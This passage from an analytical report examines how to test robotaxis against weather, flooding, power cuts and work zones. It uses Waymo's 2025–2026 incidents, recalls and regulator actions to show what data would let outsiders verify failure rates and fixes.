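9. If the claim compares the car with people, do both rates use the same kind of crash, the same places and hours, and similar weather and traffic?
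10. If the claim covers explanations, how many did the tester check against the scene in this condition, and how many did the tester edit to see whether the path changed?
11. Can an outsider recalculate the result from published data?

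## Judging robotaxi performance in storms and city traffic

The checklist applies to Waymo's claim, in its October 2025 post *Creating an all-weather Driver*, that its robotaxis already drove successfully in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. Over the next 13 months, those cars encountered a large power cut, flash floods and a severe storm during ordinary service, in conditions that no tester had chosen.

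### How Waymo tests for weather

Waymo describes four steps, which it is now applying to snow. First, it drives in the conditions, and it has collected tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, northern Michigan and the Sierra Nevada. Second, it develops one driving system for all its cities. The cars have heated, self-cleaning sensors and share information about road conditions with the rest of the fleet. Third, it validates the system on public roads, on closed courses where cars lose grip on ice, and in simulations of rare events such as a snowstorm in New Orleans. Fourth, it sets guidelines for when the cars may operate, based on local conditions.

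These are sensible methods, but Waymo gives no test results. The post includes no limits for rainfall or visibility and no count of failures. The only weather figure is the snow mileage, which is small for a safety claim. Even if the cars drove 90,000 miles in snow without a failure, a rate of one failure per 30,000 miles would still be plausible by the rule of three.

The post also doesn't mention flooding, which caused most of the trouble that followed.

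### Driving into floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reports, and Waymo suspended service in San Antonio for weeks.

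The software had recognised the hazard but responded wrongly. Slowing down is appropriate on a slippery road, but a car needs to stop before water it can't cross. Stopping in time is also hard, because by the stopping-distance formula a car at 40 mph needs about 50 metres on a wet road. The software therefore has to assess the water from at least that far away, when it is hard to tell how deep it is from the surface.

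The same day, Waymo changed its cars' maps and added weather rules to keep the cars off faster roads when flooding was likely. Four days later, it decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles. The map changes and weather rules are an interim remedy that makes a car less likely to meet a flood, but the filing describes no change in how a car responds to one. In a letter about the recall, NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo had not described the final remedy and asked for an amended report.

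The restrictions failed in Atlanta a month later. More than 2 inches (51 millimetres) of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May, according to the local newspaper AJC (2026), and an empty Waymo got stuck. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the company said the water trapped the car before the National Weather Service issued any flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect.

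Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was riding in another Waymo. The trip should have taken 20 minutes but lasted two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times, according to the account in AJC (2026):

- It tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. A Waymo agent had to reverse it out.
- It drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes, then got out by itself.
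- Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while cars in the left lane were getting through more easily. An agent reversed it out again.

If this account is right, the car entered the second flood without slowing, so its problem was different from that of the car in San Antonio. The car park also matters, because a car leaving its operational design domain (ODD) needs to detect water where it stops as well as on the road. Waymo's weather post describes cars that also learn about conditions from other road users, but this car still entered the deeper lane.

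A tester can't calculate a failure rate from one passenger's ride. Waymo said only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and the flood delayed "a handful" of others. To interpret those numbers, a tester would need to know how many cars encountered standing water and got through or turned back.

The interim remedy also depends on knowing about the flood in advance. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a burst water main, which can flood a street on a dry day with no weather alert. A tester could simulate this under a clear sky, raising the water in steps from a shallow puddle to an impassable depth. The car should cross the puddle, stop short of the deep water, and use a passable lane if there is one. An ODD limit in millimetres of rain per hour can't replace a limit on water depth, because the same rain may drain from one street and flood an underpass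 on the next.

Driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise, can also fail to detect their limits. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether one such system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving, could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. The investigation followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. Testers of such systems also have to measure how much time the driver has between the warning and the hazard.

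### The San Francisco storm

On the morning of 18 November 2026, floodwater covered two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. One passenger, Edward Frazer, reported spending an hour and a half in a Waymo that pulled over more than ten times as it met flooded streets. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) also reports that several of the company's cars caused traffic jams.

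The Oak Street incident happened at about 10:20 a.m., and Waymo paused its Bay Area service at around 11. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the suspension to heavy rain and localised flooding.

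On Oak Street, the car apparently detected that the water was unsafe to enter, which is an improvement on San Antonio. But it stopped where other drivers needed to pass. In its statements, Waymo explained why it paused the service but not why the car stopped in that lane or why it didn't move.

### Refusing to drive and blocking a street

Five days later, Waymo paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reports that the pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November with no end date, and that the mayor welcomed it. Waymo had also paused service in Texas in May because of a forecast, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026).

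Pausing service before a storm is safe. Pulling over to a dry kerb during a trip can also be safe, though it delays the passenger. Stopping in a traffic lane deserves less credit, even if it counts as a minimal risk condition, because it may protect the car but still endanger or delay everyone behind it.

The tester can tell these cases apart by recording whether the car left a passable lane open, how many minutes it blocked traffic, and whether it had passed a safer stopping place on the way. Suppose two lanes past a flood can each carry 400 cars an hour and 600 cars arrive each hour, so no lasting queue forms. If a robotaxi stops and blocks one lane, the queue grows by 200 cars an hour and reaches 100 cars after half an hour. If the robotaxi pulls into a side street instead, it still avoids the flood but doesn't cause that queue.

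Refusing to drive in bad weather also leaves riders without service, as happened in Atlanta for a week after the May flood. A tester should report the share of storm hours in which the fleet operated, alongside its failures in those hours.

### Many cars needing help at once

Tests of a single car can miss a problem that appears only when a fleet meets the same condition. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm that it's safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But so many requests came at once that staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

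*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that some of those cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The software had detected its own uncertainty and requested help, which would usually be the right response for one car.

A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 130 arrive. The backlog grows by 30 a minute, so after 20 minutes 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes six minutes to reach the front. If the cars asked a quarter less often, about 98 requests would arrive each minute and staff could keep up. Waymo's remedy is to give cars information about regional power cuts so that they ask less often. This removes some human checks, so a tester should count collisions at dark signals as well as delays.

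The jams were also hard to clear because robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to move particular cars before others can leave, which is difficult if the system handles each car independently. A fleet test should therefore put many cars in the same few streets, turn off the traffic signals, and limit the number of staff who can respond.

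The November storm may have caused a similar overload. Frazer, a passenger, couldn't reach Waymo's support line and guessed that too many people were calling. However, the staff who talk to passengers may not be the ones who help the cars.

California's 2026 rules let emergency officials send an electronic request for an operator to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car with floodwater ahead and a queue behind may be unable to comply. Testers could measure how many cars get out, and how quickly, when such a request arrives during a traffic jam.

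### The freeway restriction had a different cause

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November, a week before the San Francisco flood. News of the restriction came out on 17 November, the day before the flood, but the DMV's stated reasons don't include weather. A DMV spokesperson cited repeated entries into active construction zones and an apparent attempt to get past a police traffic break, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

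Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November and that a Waymo tried to pass patrol cars slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, and that the company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Rides on city streets continued.

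Waymo had already tried to stop its cars from entering closed roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July, describes six events in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs for closed ramps, and seven cars in the Bay Area that drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. New software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June, but three cars entered a closure again in November.

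On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, some of which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Police officers also had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions during the December power cut, so a test with unlit traffic lights should include an officer whose gestures override the four-way stop.

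### Explanations that outsiders could check

Waymo has published some explanation for each of these events, but an outsider would need records that it hasn't published alongside them.

| Event | Waymo's explanation | Records needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio flood | The software detected the water, but the car only slowed | Detections, planned paths and speeds |
| Atlanta flood | The water came before any alert or internal trigger | Weather alerts and Waymo's trigger settings |
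| San Francisco power cut | Staff couldn't answer requests fast enough | Time of each request and reply |
| Bay Area work zones in May | The software gave other hazards priority, failed to recognise the work zone, or both | Detected cones and the scores of alternative paths |
| Car stopped on Oak Street | The statements cover only the pause in service | Camera images, planned path and any requests for help |

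The times of public weather alerts are the main exception, so outsiders can check part of the Atlanta explanation against them. Videos and passengers' accounts show what some of the cars did, but not what their software detected.

The work-zone explanation shows how readable outputs could help diagnose an error. "Failed to recognise" describes a perception fault, while giving another hazard priority is a planning fault, and the two need different repairs. If the software's record shows the cones in the right place but its planned path runs between them, perception worked and the fault was in planning. If the cones are missing from the record, the car may have treated the lane as open. Waymo could also replay the scene without the other hazard, as in the scene-editing tests, to check whether that hazard caused the error.

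Waymo's staff wrote these explanations after the events, so none of them is written reasoning that a car produced as it drove. They may well be accurate, since the company has the recordings, but nobody outside Waymo can remove the water or the cones from a scene and check whether the plan changes. According to Sierra Daily News, the new California rules include broader data reporting. This will help with such checks only if outsiders can see the reports and the reports include what the software detected and planned.

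### Checking whether a repair worked

A regulator can test a repair by counting incidents before and after it, without knowing how the software works. NHTSA is doing this with Waymo's software for handling stopped school buses. It opened a query on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents occurred after the date Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026).

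If most incidents happen after a repair, that is a good reason to investigate, but the counts alone don't show that the repair had no effect. Suppose there were 8 incidents over 10 million miles before a repair and 12 over 30 million miles after it. The rate fell by half, from 0.8 to 0.4 per million miles. For school bus incidents, a rate per encounter with a stopped bus would be better than a rate per mile.

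If Waymo keeps its cars parked during storms, fewer of them will drive into floodwater, even if the software is no better at recognising it. To show that a final remedy works, Waymo would have to count the times its cars encountered standing water and report how often they crossed safely, turned back, blocked a lane or got stuck.
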